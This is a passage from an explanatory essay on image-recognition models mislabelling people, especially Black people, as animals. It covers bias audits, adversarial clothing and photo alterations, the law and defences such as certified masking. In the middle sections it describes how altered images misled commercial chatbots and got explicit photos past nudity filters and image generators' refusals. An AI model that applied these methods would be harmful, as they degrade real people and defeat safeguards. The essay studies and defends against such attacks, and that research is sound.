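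Racial categories in such audits also need careful interpretation. The labels in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025), for example, record how people appear to others based on visual cues, not how they identify. This is partly an advantage here, since a model also classifies people by appearance alone.

### Does more training data help?

A larger training set might fix the problem at Google if the cause was too few photographs of Black people. *On Hate Scaling Laws for Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compares two versions of CLIP that have the same design but were trained on different collections of captioned pictures from the web: LAION-400M, with 400 million pictures, and LAION-2B-en, with 2.3 billion. It also tests OpenAI's own version.

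The photographs showed 597 people with neutral expressions, in identical grey T-shirts against a white background, so clothing and scenery couldn't influence the result. The people had stated their own race and gender. The models chose between "human being" and the same seven offensive labels OpenAI had used.

| Training data | Labelled "human being" | Black women labelled "criminal" | Black men labelled "criminal" |
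|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's collection | 13% | 22% | 20% |
| LAION-400M | 19% | 21% | 14% |
| LAION-2B-en | 9% | 41% | 77% |

With the larger collection, the share of people labelled "human being" halved, but most of the extra errors were the labels "criminal" and "suspicious person" rather than animals. The study is strong evidence that more data can make offensive labels more common, but it provides only weak evidence about animal labels.

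The low figures for "human being" also depend on the wording. OpenAI's model put most FairFace photographs in one of the 14 racial categories, but chose "human being" for only 13% of these portraits. People rarely caption a photograph "a human being", so CLIP has probably seen few examples of the phrase. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that another choice of labels could reverse the results. They used the same labels for both models, so the difference between the results for the two training sets is more trustworthy than any single percentage. However, they compared only one pair of models, and details of the training may have differed too.

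They found a second possible cause in the captions. A hate-speech detector flagged some LAION captions that included the word "gorilla", and some of the pictures with these captions were racist depictions of Black people. The detector flagged about 0.30% of the sampled captions in the smaller collection and 0.34% in the larger one. At that rate, the larger collection's 2.3 billion captions would include about eight million flagged ones. A model trained to match pictures with their text learns from these captions too. Adding photographs of Black people would help with the shortage that the former Google employees described, but it wouldn't remove what the model had learned from racist text.

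Similarly, Goyal, Romero-Soriano and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness Indicators for Systematic Assessments of Visual Feature Extractors*, found that models trained on unfiltered web pictures without captions or labels produced fewer harmful labels, and smaller differences between groups, than models trained on labelled ImageNet pictures. The models also differed in the amount and source of their training data, so the lack of labels may not fully explain the result.

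*DataComp* (2023) provides the clearest evidence that CLIP models need not give people non-human labels as often as OpenAI found. It repeated OpenAI's test with new CLIP models trained on filtered collections of web pictures, and no group received a non-human label more than 0.1% of the time. Many of these models had learned from pictures with blurred faces, which may have weakened any link between facial features and animal words. A rate of 0.1% would still produce a million errors in a billion photographs.

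### Later audits

Hazirbas, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The Bias of Harmful Label Associations in Vision-Language Models*, found much higher rates than OpenAI had. They used faces cropped from videos of 5,567 people in seven countries and gave the models the 1,000 ImageNet labels plus "people" and "face". The 20 labels they classed as harmful were 18 apes and monkeys, "pig" and "cockroach". They counted a result as harmful if at least three of a model's five highest-scoring labels were among those 20.

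The rate was 72.9% for people with the darkest skin and 21.6% for people with lighter skin. For BLIP-2, a newer model that also did better on standard tests of accuracy, the rates were 44.5% and 6.7%. We can't infer much about everyday use from the overall level, because about 400 of the ImageNet labels are animals and only a few labels fit a close-up of a face. The 18 primate labels are also close in meaning, so when one scores highly, others are likely to as well. But the models used the same labels for everyone in the study, so the choice of labels doesn't by itself explain why the rate was three to seven times as high for people with dark skin.

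Gender had no such consistent effect across models. One version of CLIP gave harmful labels to 57.5% of women and 27.5% of men, while BLIP-2 did so for 33.6% of women and 45.7% of men.

Two findings suggest that the models were responding to faces more than to poor lighting or an unlucky frame. For 245 people, or 4.4%, every video led to a harmful result. Face masks, which hide the nose and mouth, sharply reduced the rate of harmful results.

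More recent audits have focused on other kinds of bias. *Breaking Language Barriers or Reinforcing Bias?* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) tested three multilingual versions of CLIP in ten languages, with prompts that included "photo of a <group> animal" and "photo of a <group> criminal". Bias varied widely by language, so an audit in English can miss errors that appear in Hindi or Xhosa. However, the study's main measure concerns crime, and some figures in its text do not match its tables.

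In *FairLens*, Khazaie, Radwan and Raza (2026) asked eight current vision-language models more than 100,000 questions each about photographs of faces. The most common failure was drawing conclusions that no photograph can support, such as whether someone is ill, threatening or qualified for a job. The worst model did this for 99% of the questions it should have declined to answer. These models write free text, so auditors have to ask the right question to discover an animal label. We can't assume that the high rates for CLIP and BLIP-2 apply to these models.

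### Is "zebra" as harmful as "gorilla"?

*Identifying Implicit Social Biases in Vision-Language Models* (Hamidieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of harm from biased systems. Allocative harm is unfairness in who gets resources, such as a job or a loan, and representational harm is a misrepresentation of people that can reinforce stereotypes. When Google Photos labelled Alciné a gorilla, the label itself was the harm, and he lost no money or service.

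The label was harmful because it repeated an old racist comparison. Birhane and colleagues cite scholarship that traces comparisons between Black people and apes back to the thirteenth century. European travellers described West Africans as beast-like, and Europeans later displayed African people in zoos. People used the idea that Black people were less than human to justify slavery and colonialism. More recently, cartoonists have drawn Barack Obama as a chimpanzee, and Black footballers in Europe still face the same insult.

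In 2008, the psychologist Phillip Atiba Goff and colleagues tested whether this association affects people who may not consciously hold it. They flashed photographs of faces too briefly for participants to notice, then showed blurred pictures of animals that gradually became clearer. Participants recognised apes, but not other animals, sooner after exposure to Black faces.

In another of their experiments, participants first saw words for apes or big cats, again too briefly to notice, and then watched a video of police beating a man. Those who saw the ape words were more likely to think the beating was justified if they believed the man was Black. The big-cat words, used as a control, did not have this effect. Goff and colleagues also examined newspaper reports on defendants who could face the death penalty in Philadelphia. The reports used more ape-related language about Black defendants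 than about white ones, and more about those sentenced to death than about those who were spared.

Psychologists have since failed to replicate many experiments with hidden cues like these, so the exact effects are uncertain. The newspaper study does not have this problem, but it shows only a correlation. Together, the results suggest that the species matters, because comparing a Black person to an ape, unlike comparing them to a zebra, draws on an association that has accompanied real violence.

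Auditors also treat only some animal labels as harmful. Goyal and colleagues count a label only if it would harm certain groups. Their list includes "swine", "rat", "snake" and "slug" as well as apes and monkeys, but not "zebra" or "giraffe". "Dog" counts when the picture shows only a face, but not automatically when it shows a whole scene, because the person might be holding a dog.

By this standard, the usual detectors can do less harm of this kind than CLIP, because COCO's labels don't include apes, monkeys, pigs or rats.

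The label "zebra" can also be harmful. *The Generative AI Ethics Playbook* (2025) includes demeaning a group and erasing it among several forms of representational harm. "Gorilla" demeans a group, while "zebra" comes closer to erasing, in which a system fails to recognise people of a particular group at all. A single zebra label is just a strange mistake, but if a camera labelled Black pedestrians as zebras, or as any other animal, ten times as often as white pedestrians, it would be treating Black pedestrians as less recognisably human.

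A list of species can't capture every insult either. *AnimalFarm* (2026) examines hateful caricatures in which the artist has replaced the person with an animal character. In one example, a hate detector called Q16 gave the human version a 0.88 probability of being hateful but gave the cat version only 0.38, even though the cat had the same exaggerated features. This pair was selected as an example, so it doesn't show how often the detector fails, but it does show that "cat", which seems as harmless as "zebra", can carry a racist stereotype in some contexts.

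Whether the person chose the label also matters. Someone who buys a Cap_able sweater wants the giraffe label and can take the sweater off. Alciné did not choose the label that appeared in his own photo collection, and a person has no choice either when an attacker deliberately puts such a label on them.

### Do attacks succeed more often on some people?

There is a simple reason to expect that they might. In the linear toy model described earlier, an attack raises "zebra" relative to "person" by an amount proportional to ε, and a change of 8/255 closes a gap of 4.7. The budget needed for a given gap is therefore

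$$\varepsilon=\frac{\text{gap}}{m\,n}=\frac{\text{gap}}{150.5}$$

For someone whose "person" score is 1 above "zebra", that is about 1.7/255, and for someone with a gap of 4, it is about 6.8/255. The table shows the results of the same attack on both people at different budgets. The numbers are invented for illustration.

| Budget | Gap the attack can close | Person with a gap of 1 | Person with a gap of 4 |
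|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 0.6 | person | person |
| 2/255 | 1.2 | zebra | person |
| 4/255 | 2.4 | zebra | person |
| 8/255 | 4.7 | zebra | zebra |

The model labels both people correctly without an attack, so an ordinary accuracy test would show no difference between them. If one group tends to have smaller gaps, its members are easier to relabel even though the model seems equally accurate for everyone. The difference in success rates appears only at moderate attack budgets, because very weak attacks fail on everyone and very strong ones succeed on everyone. With full access to an ordinary classifier, many-step attacks can produce almost any label at quite small budgets, so a study that reports only success rates could easily miss the disparity.

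Nanda and colleagues proposed a measure that avoids this problem in *Fairness Through Robustness* (2021). They looked at $d(x)$, the smallest change that makes a model mislabel image $x$, and compared how often it exceeds some size $\tau$ inside and outside a group $G$:

$$\Big|\,P\big(d(x)>\tau\mid x\in G\big)-P\big(d(x)>\tau\mid x\notin G\big)\Big|$$

They counted only images that the model labels correctly before any attack. Nobody can calculate the distance $d(x)$ exactly for a large network, so they estimated it from above and below. An attack that succeeds with a change of size 3 proves that the distance is at most 3, and a test with random noise gives a size below which no attack can succeed against a smoothed version of the model.

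The study found such robustness disparities in several networks and image datasets, both between kinds of object and between people of different races and genders. This supports the main point of the toy example, that a model can be accurate for two groups and still be easier to fool for one of them. But none of the study's tasks involved mistaking a person for an animal, so it doesn't identify who is most at risk of that.

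CLIP's errors without an attack suggest which groups an attack would affect most. CLIP gives a person a non-human label when the gap between the scores of the human and non-human labels is below zero, and a group with many such errors probably also has many people just above zero. If the gaps follow a bell curve with the same spread in each group, the average gap is 1.06 standard deviations for Black people, 14.4% of whom fall below zero, and 1.60 for white people, 5.5% of whom do. An attack that lowers every gap by one standard deviation would then leave about 48% of the Black people and 27% of the white people with a non-human label, increasing the difference from 9 percentage points to 20.

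This is a guess about what an attack would do, and it could be wrong for two reasons. First, in a real network, the effect of changing a pixel differs between photographs, so someone with a gap of 4 is as easy to relabel as someone with a gap of 1 if each pixel has four times the effect. Second, the gap depends on the target label. Three of the four non-human labels in OpenAI's audit were apes, and a face that CLIP places fairly close to "gorilla" may not be close to "zebra" or "giraffe".

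The only recent attack results with a breakdown by race show the opposite pattern. Zhang and colleagues altered photographs of ten celebrities so that commercial chatbots would mistake them for one another. The attacks succeeded in 62% of cases when the person in the photograph and the target were both white, and also when both were South Asian. When either was Black, the rate was never above 29%. Attacks succeeded more often when the target was a man than when it was a woman, and the lowest rate by gender, 23%, was for photographs of men with women as targets.

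The comparison includes only three white, three Black and two South Asian celebrities. The two South Asian celebrities allow only two altered photographs, one in each direction. With four chatbots, that gives eight answers, so the 62% figure for this group probably means five out of eight. Zhang and colleagues call the results preliminary and note that pose, camera angle and photo composition could explain the differences.

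Even if this result were reliable, it wouldn't show which people are most easily labelled as animals. Getting a model to label one celebrity as another depends on how well the model distinguishes their faces, while getting it to label a person as a zebra depends on how strongly it recognises the person as human. People in a particular group could therefore be hard to mislabel as someone else but easy to mislabel as animals.

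Even less is known about how the effect of adversarial clothing differs between people. Researchers usually report how its success varies with pose, distance and light, but seldom with the wearer's skin tone or age. If a detector already gives someone a lower "person" score, a patterned shirt doesn't have to reduce the score as much to hide them. This could help a person who wants to avoid detection, but it could endanger a pedestrian whom a car's camera has to recognise.

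## What could the attack be used for, and against whom?

Making a system label a person as an animal could help people protect their own privacy, intruders avoid setting off an alarm, or someone humiliate another person. The same error could endanger a pedestrian, whether or not an attacker caused it.

| Use | Who chooses the label | Who bears it | What the attacker must control |
|---|---|---|---|
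| Privacy | The wearer | The wearer | Their own clothes |
| Getting past an alarm | The intruder | The intruder, at the property owner's expense | Their own clothes |
| Degrading someone | A third party | The person in the photograph | The image file before the system reads it |
| Making a car misjudge a pedestrian | An attacker, or nobody | The pedestrian | What the pedestrian wears or carries |

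Bluewin's *Are AI cameras overwhelmed by outfits like these?* reports that Cap_able already sells privacy knitwear, starting at 560 euros. When Cap_able's founder, Rachele Didero, began designing it in 2018, people thought of her as someone who made masks for bank robbers. The company's footage shows animal labels, but it doesn't show anyone escaping identification by a working surveillance system.

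### Alarms that ignore animals

A camera alarm that analyses images can send an alert either only when the detector reports a person, or for any movement that the detector doesn't attribute to an animal, so that a cat in the garden doesn't set it off.

| Detector's output for an intruder | Alarm that looks for people | Alarm that filters out animals |
|---|---|---|
| "Person" | alert | alert |
| Nothing | silent | alert |
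| "Umbrella" | silent | alert |
| "Dog" | silent | silent |

An animal label gives an intruder an extra advantage only if the alarm filters out animals. Many household motion sensors detect moving sources of heat rather than analysing images, so a printed pattern doesn't affect them.

In the Mozilla Foundation's small trial, several garments stopped a consumer camera from sending its "human detected" alert. The trial didn't test whether a camera would mistake the wearer for a pet. The closest evidence comes from Huang and colleagues, who filmed volunteers wearing "dog" camouflage. The detector still labelled the volunteers "person" in 23% of frames, and a single such frame could set off the alert.

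It is unclear whether any burglar has tried this. *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (Nguyen, Fernando et al., 2023) describes the Joker and Vendetta masks that armed robbers often wear, which are a much simpler disguise.

### Altering someone else's photograph

A third party can carry out the attack by altering a photograph, without the victim's cooperation or access to the model's parameters. Zhang and colleagues, who made commercial chatbots mistake one celebrity for another, call the general method "AI authority laundering". The chatbot accurately describes what its image encoder registered, and readers believe the description because they trust the chatbot. Training a model not to insult people doesn't prevent this, because nothing in the encoder's output indicates that the image shows a person. The attacker can also test many versions privately and post only one that works.

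Zhang and colleagues altered a photograph of the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo, using a picture of an overweight person as the target. Grok then identified Elon Musk as being in better shape than Ronaldo, citing Musk's "leaner physique". In another test, they altered a screenshot of an article about a drug arrest, and Grok identified Musk as the person arrested. Neither test used an animal as the target.

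Their attack on nudity filters came closer. They altered ten explicit photographs towards pictures of dolls and teddy bears, and two commercial filters then rated the results as harmless. Three image generators had refused to turn the original photographs into cartoons, but they accepted 70% to 92% of the versions altered towards teddy bears, and the cartoons still showed the explicit content. The systems apparently mistook the altered photographs for pictures of toys.

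Most of these attacks work only if readers believe the answer. But a degrading animal label can hurt even if everybody knows it is wrong, especially when it calls a Black person an ape, which repeats an old racist insult. The photograph still has to look normal, so that the insult seems to come from the chatbot and not from whoever posted the picture.

Zhang and colleagues describe such attacks "in the wild" as a future possibility. They reported their findings to xAI, the company behind Grok, in February 2026 and received no reply.

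### Pedestrians

A self-driving car that mistakes a pedestrian for a dog should still brake, but the wrong label can affect how its software predicts the person's movement. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US crash investigators found that the software had labelled her a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object at different moments, but never a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, the software predicted where she would go next without using her earlier path.

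Nobody had attacked that car. An attacker would have to control something the pedestrian wears or carries, though someone in privacy clothing might cause the same error by accident. Tests of adversarial patterns on detectors don't show how great the danger is, because they leave out the rest of the car, such as its other sensors and brakes. It is unclear whether such a pattern has ever contributed to a crash.

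### Was it an attack or the model's own error?

If a chatbot calls a Black man in a wedding photograph a gorilla, you can't tell from the answer alone whether the model made the error by itself, as Google Photos did in 2015, or someone altered the photograph.

Someone can cause the error on purpose without altering anything. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a "test set attack", which relies on the model getting some ordinary images wrong. In OpenAI's audit, CLIP gave 14.4% of the photographs of Black people a non-human label. At that rate, trying ten such photographs would give a 79% chance of at least one error, if the errors were independent.

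The original file would be the most useful evidence. If the model labels the original "person" and the posted copy "gorilla", the difference between the two files caused the error. Compression also changes pixels, so investigators would need a control, such as 100 copies of the original with random changes of the same size. If nearly all the copies keep the label "person", an accidental cause is unlikely, because the effects of random changes on the label mostly cancel out, while those of an attacker's changes add up.

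Without the original, investigators could test other photographs of the same man. If the system often labeled unaltered photographs of him as an animal, that would suggest the model was at fault. If it got only one of many photographs wrong, the cause could be an attack or an isolated mistake by the model. If investigators suspected his clothing, they could film him again in plain clothes.

These tests also require records. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) urges researchers to design systems that provide suitable logging and alerts during an attack and that people can investigate afterwards. A log would need to include the exact file and the version of the model, since a later version may not make the same error.

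Proof of tampering wouldn't rule out bias in the model. If much smaller changes were enough to produce an animal label for Black people than for others, that would suggest that the model's bias had made the attack easier.

### Would a mask do the job?

Gilmer and colleagues doubted that real attackers need the small changes that most research on adversarial examples studies. They looked for a real product or service that an attacker could exploit only with changes nobody would notice, and found no compelling example. One of the researchers, Ian Goodfellow, had helped invent the fast gradient sign method.

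Gilmer and colleagues object mainly that attackers have easier options. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag over it, which works in any light and requires no knowledge of machine learning. Someone who has to get past both a guard and a face recognition system would prefer a good prosthetic disguise to patterned glasses that fool only the software. Gilmer and colleagues also collected examples of people fooling Not Hotdog, an app that checks photographs for hot dogs, with everyday objects and a dachshund in a hot dog costume.

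For someone who only wants to keep their face from being recognised, a mask is a better choice than a printed pattern. It hides most of the face from any software, while a pattern may stop working after the software is updated. A mask is less useful against an alarm that detects people, because a masked person still has a person's shape.

The objection fails when people will also look at the image. Someone who wants a chatbot to insult a woman when shown her portrait can't cover her face, because viewers would then see why the answer was wrong. Zhang and colleagues argue that chatbots have created many situations in which users see the image but have no sign that the model is responding to something different from what they see.

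However, that reply doesn't show that the change must be invisible. People who see a photograph online rarely have the original for comparison, so the altered version only has to look like an ordinary picture. Gilmer and colleagues had already considered it realistic that someone would, in a similar case, alter a compromising picture to get it past a filter while keeping the person recognisable. Zhang and colleagues' attack on nudity filters came close to that scenario eight years later.

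### Who benefits from a system that is harder to fool?

Nguyen and colleagues call adversarial clothing and accessories a severe threat to the security and safety of surveillance systems. Albert, Penney and colleagues (2020), in *Politics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, object to treating everyone who resists such a system as an attacker. They point out that a face recognition system can't tell whether a person in a mask is a protester or a bank robber. A defence that stops the robber therefore also stops the protester.

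Albert and colleagues imagine how an arms race could make surveillance more intrusive. Protesters cover their faces, and a repressive state improves its software to recognise partly covered faces. The protesters turn to adversarial clothing, then to adversarial glasses, and the state responds each time. Eventually it stops relying on faces and identifies people by their irises or the way they walk. Albert and colleagues admit that the scenario may seem far-fetched.

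Adversarial changes can also protect the people in a photograph. Albert and colleagues suggest that photographers could add such changes to pictures of a protest before publishing them, so that software can't automatically identify the people shown. The method is much the same as in an attack meant to degrade someone.

Albert and colleagues want companies to check their customers' human rights records and to refuse to strengthen systems that governments use against protesters. They also propose tools that log attacks and switch themselves off when misused. They concede that voluntary rules have done little to stop governments from abusing commercial spyware. They don't discuss the fact that the logs, which could be used to establish who caused an animal label, would include images of people who were trying not to be recorded.

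Making image recognition systems harder to fool is easier to justify for some uses than for others. Few people would object to a car that recognises pedestrians whatever they wear, or to a chatbot that describes a portrait correctly after someone has tampered with it. But a camera at a protest may run the same openly available detector as a car, and a developer who makes that detector harder to fool can't limit the improvement to the car. Restricting who may use a system, and for what, is therefore more practical than leaving detectors weak.

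### What the law says

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and lists adversarial examples among the threats that technical measures must address. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the article applies only to high-risk systems, such as certain systems in education or law enforcement, so it probably wouldn't cover an ordinary photo app.

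These duties don't apply yet. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law postponed them in July 2026, days before the first were due to apply on 2 August. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses in listed fields such as law enforcement, and from 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

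Article 15 requires a system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults, but its protection against attacks has to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Nolte and colleagues read this as a slightly lower standard for attacks, because a company has less control over them. This would give a company a reason to blame an attacker when it faces a complaint about an animal label.

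Article 15 covers attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter a system's output by exploiting its weaknesses. These third parties seem to include protesters in adversarial sweaters as well as burglars. The article would require the makers of high-risk systems to guard against the sweaters, though it doesn't forbid anyone to wear them. Albert and colleagues worry about this kind of strengthening.

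A separate part of the Act has restricted live facial recognition since 2 February 2025. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that police may use it in public places only to search for missing people or victims of certain crimes, to prevent serious and imminent threats such as terrorist attacks, or to find suspects in serious crimes. National law must permit each exception, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives an example of a banned use, in which police cameras look for wanted people in a shopping mall. According to Bluewin, Germany changed its law on 10 July 2026 to allow live facial recognition at railway stations in situations of particular risk.

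The ban concerns identifying people. A camera that only detects people, drawing a box labelled "person" without comparing the face with a database, falls outside it. Cap_able's sweaters fool this kind of system. Shops that use facial recognition for their own purposes are also outside the ban, although the rules for high-risk systems may apply to them.

In the United States, deceiving a model could raise questions under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law. *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) predicted that courts would read that law narrowly. The Supreme Court did so a year later in *Van Buren v. United States*, although that case concerned a police officer's misuse of a database, not an adversarial image.

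Wearing the clothes appears legal in most situations. In *Legal Opinion on the Production, Marketing and Use of Knitted Garments*, Blengino, Perlo and Sacchetto (2023) compare Cap_able's knitwear with encryption and ad blockers, and treat it as a legitimate way to exercise the right to privacy under European law. They wrote the opinion for Cap_able, so it isn't independent, and it predates the final AI Act.

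American laws against masks could matter more. ICNL's *Anti-Mask Laws in the United States* lists such laws in 23 states and Washington, D.C., as of September 2025. Many apply only if the wearer commits a crime or intends to intimidate someone. None of the summaries mentions patterns designed to fool software, and most of the laws concern covering the face or hiding one's identity from others, which a sweater doesn't do. Some are broader. Louisiana's covers a disguise "of any kind" meant to prevent others from readily recognising the wearer. A court would have to decide whether a pattern that fools a camera but no human counts as a disguise.

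Police have used mask bans against protesters. The Marshall Project (2024) reports that a few weeks after Nassau County in New York passed its ban, police arrested a 26-year-old man at a protest for covering his face with a keffiyeh, a scarf associated with support for Palestinians. They charged him with no other crime.

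## Which defences keep a person labelled as a person?

No current defence keeps a person labelled as a person against every attack. Adversarial training makes faint pixel changes much less effective, and some masking methods can guarantee a label if the attacker controls only a small square of the image. Patterned clothing covers a much larger area, and in a 2025 study one outfit defeated nine defences in front of a real camera.

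### Training on attacked pictures

In adversarial training, developers attack a model during its training and teach it the correct labels for the attacked pictures. They look for the model $f$ that solves

$$\min_{f}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{|\delta_i|\le\varepsilon} L\big(f(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the largest loss an attacker can cause by changing a picture $x$, with correct label $y$, within the budget ε. The developer solves the outer minimum by adjusting the model so that the average loss stays low even after the attacker's change. Developers usually approximate the inner maximum with a few steps of PGD on each training picture. Three steps need three extra gradient calculations, so training takes roughly four times as much computation.

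RobustBench, a public ranking of defended classifiers, tests them with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that a model still labels correctly under attack. The table shows results for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny pictures that each have one of ten labels. The ImageNet figures come from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026).

| Model | Budget | Accuracy on unaltered images | Robust accuracy |
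|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 8/255 | 94.8% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' early defence | 8/255 | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| CIFAR-10, top of the ranking | 8/255 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| ImageNet, most robust model | 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The ImageNet model mislabels 21 of every 100 pictures without an attack, so the attack adds about 17 errors. Any wrong label counts as an error, so an attacker who needs a specific label, such as "zebra", would succeed less often. Results from either collection are weak evidence about pictures of people, because CIFAR-10's labels are all animals or vehicles and ImageNet has hardly any labels for people.

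Defences also make models less accurate on unaltered images. Bunzel found that the 30 ImageNet models in the ranking were on average 8.5 percentage points less accurate on these images than undefended models of the same design. The newest model in the ranking dates from 2024.

Adversarial training assumes that the attacker stays within the budget. A model trained at 4/255 has no particular protection against the changes of 8/255 or 16/255 that researchers use on chatbots, and the budget doesn't limit the pattern on a printed sweater. Some other defences fail even within the budget. Three published in 2019 and 2020 have a robust accuracy below 0.3% in the ranking, which is hardly better than no defence.

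A model that withstands small changes to a picture can still disagree with people about what the picture shows. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures, each of which got different, confident labels from two robust ImageNet classifiers, for example "lion" and "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels. On pictures designed to make a classifier disagree with another, its label matched a participant's choice about half the time, no better than chance. The majority choice of the other participants matched 85% to 87% of the time. The pictures were deliberately hard cases, and none of the labels was a person.

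### Finding and removing the pattern

Another family of defences looks for a suspicious pattern and removes or weakens it before the detector runs. Local gradient smoothing (LGS) tones down areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply. Jedi slides a window across the image to find areas where the pixel values are unusually unpredictable, then fills them in with plausible content. Segment and Complete (SAC) uses a trained network to mark the patch, completes its outline and removes everything inside.

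These methods rely on the pattern standing out from the rest of the picture and on enough of the person remaining once it is removed. They can also damage harmless pictures. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) digitally dressed people in random textures that weren't designed to fool anything. SAC lowered the detector's average precision for "person" from 89 to 48, while LGS and Jedi hardly changed it.

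The main test in their October 2025 study used real clothes and the detector Faster R-CNN. The researchers designed one outfit, a shirt and trousers, to fool the undefended detector. They designed another to fool three versions at once: the undefended detector, one with adversarial training, and one with feature norm clipping (FNC), which limits unusually strong responses inside the network. Two people turned in circles in front of a camera, and the researchers measured how often each outfit succeeded.

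| Defence | How it works | Outfit made for the undefended detector | Outfit made for three versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 96% | 96% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on attacked pictures | 5% | 65% |
| IDBD | Finds unpredictable areas with sharp contrasts | 25% | 70% |
| LGS | Tones down sharp contrasts | 28% | 83% |
| UDF | Adds a trained frame to the image | 73% | 81% |
| Jedi | Finds unpredictable areas and fills them in | 79% | 88% |
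| APE | Limits unusual responses in suspicious areas | 92% | 95% |
| SAC | Marks the patch and removes it | 96% | 96% |
| NAPGuard | Uses a trained detector to find the patch | 96% | 96% |
| FNC | Limits strong responses everywhere | 95% | 98% |

An attack counted as a success if no "person" box with a confidence above 0.5 overlapped the wearer by more than 0.5. A "dog" label, a badly placed box and a complete miss all count as successes, and the study doesn't report how often the detector gave an animal label.

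Adversarial training looks excellent in the first column of results, even though the developers had trained that model against faint changes of 4/255, not against clothing. But it failed in most frames against the second outfit. A defence can therefore seem much stronger than it is if it has faced only attacks that weren't designed to defeat it. SAC and NAPGuard had exactly the same success rates as the undefended detector for every outfit in the study, so they probably never recognised the clothing as a patch.

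These failures generally happen because many defences assume a small patch. Zhang and colleagues tested this digitally by attacking FNC with square patches designed to beat it. FNC helped against a patch of the usual size, but when the sides were 50% longer, the defended detector did no better than an undefended one. A larger pattern gives the attacker more pixels to work with and leaves less of the person for the detector to recognise.

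### Guarantees from masked images

Certified defences prove that no patch up to a given size can change the label of a particular image. The method in Levine and Feizi's *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) hides all of an image except a narrow vertical strip, classifies the visible strip, and repeats this for every position of the strip. It then gives the image the label that came up most often.

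Suppose an image is 32 pixels wide and each strip is 4 pixels wide. A strip starts at every pixel column, and strips that run over the right edge continue on the left, so there are 32 strips with one vote each. A patch 5 pixels wide touches 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 strips and can change at most 8 votes. Each vote that switches from "person" to "dog" narrows the lead by 2, so a lead of 16 is enough to keep the label "person" if "person" wins ties.

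| Photograph | Votes without a patch | Worst result with a patch | Is "person" guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | person 25, dog 7 | person 17, dog 15 | Yes |
| B | person 23, dog 9 | person 15, dog 17 | No |

The guarantee holds whatever the patch looks like and however much the attacker knows, but it doesn't cover wide patches. A patch that spans 14 of the 32 columns touches 17 strips, so "person" would need a lead of 34 votes, and there are only 32.

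The method also greatly reduces accuracy, because a narrow strip shows so little of the image. In Levine and Feizi's tests on ImageNet, it labelled 44.6% of unaltered images correctly and could guarantee the correct label against a patch 42 pixels wide for 13.9%.

*PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) hides a small part of the image at a time, using a set of masks in which at least one covers the adversarial patch, wherever it is. If the classifier gives the same label under every mask, the method returns that label. If not, it takes each masked image whose label differs from the majority and adds every possible second mask in turn. If one of these images keeps its label under every second mask, the method returns that label. Otherwise, it returns the majority label.

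Suppose a patch on a man's shirt makes the classifier answer "dog" under 35 of 36 masks, while the remaining mask covers the patch and the answer is "person". The answer stays "person" whichever second mask is added to that image, so the method returns "person". If the attacker makes the classifier label one of the other masked images "cat", adding a second mask that covers the patch changes the answer to "person", so the method discards "cat". This reasoning holds only if the classifier labels the unpatched photograph "person" under all 666 combinations of one or two of the 36 masks.

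Xiang and colleagues' defence labelled 83.9% of unaltered ImageNet pictures correctly and guaranteed a correct label for 62.1% against a square patch covering 2% of the image. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends this defence to classifiers that can give one image several labels, such as "person" and "dog".

Masking works poorly when a mask hides the detail that determines the label. In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) found that PatchCleanser with normally trained classifiers could guarantee correct labels for at most 4.8% of traffic signs, because one mask can cover the digits of a speed limit. Training a classifier on masked signs raised this to 60.0%, but accuracy on unaltered signs with the defence fell from 96.1% to 93.7%. Similarly, a single mask may hide the whole of a person who is far from the camera.

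PatchCleanser's 62.1% was measured on a test set for which researchers have the unaltered pictures and correct labels, so a camera operator can't use it to tell whether the picture on the screen is safe. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that earlier masking methods of this type can't certify a picture that already contains a successful patch. The paper's own method uses up to four masks. It recovered and certified the correct label for 35% of the ImageNet pictures in which a patch 16 pixels wide had fooled the undefended classifier. Certifying the 50,000 pictures in ImageNet's validation set took 34 hours on one graphics card, or about 2.4 seconds per picture, which is too slow for live video.

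A certificate guarantees only that a patch hasn't changed the label. If a classifier labels an unaltered photograph of a Black man "gorilla", Zhou and colleagues' method could certify that label.

### Checking other frames, sensors and models

Comparing several video frames helps if errors are occasional. Suppose a system takes the majority label from five frames and the errors are independent. If each frame has a 20% chance of an animal label, the majority is wrong 6% of the time. If the chance is 80%, the majority is wrong 94% of the time, so voting makes an attack that already works in most frames more effective.

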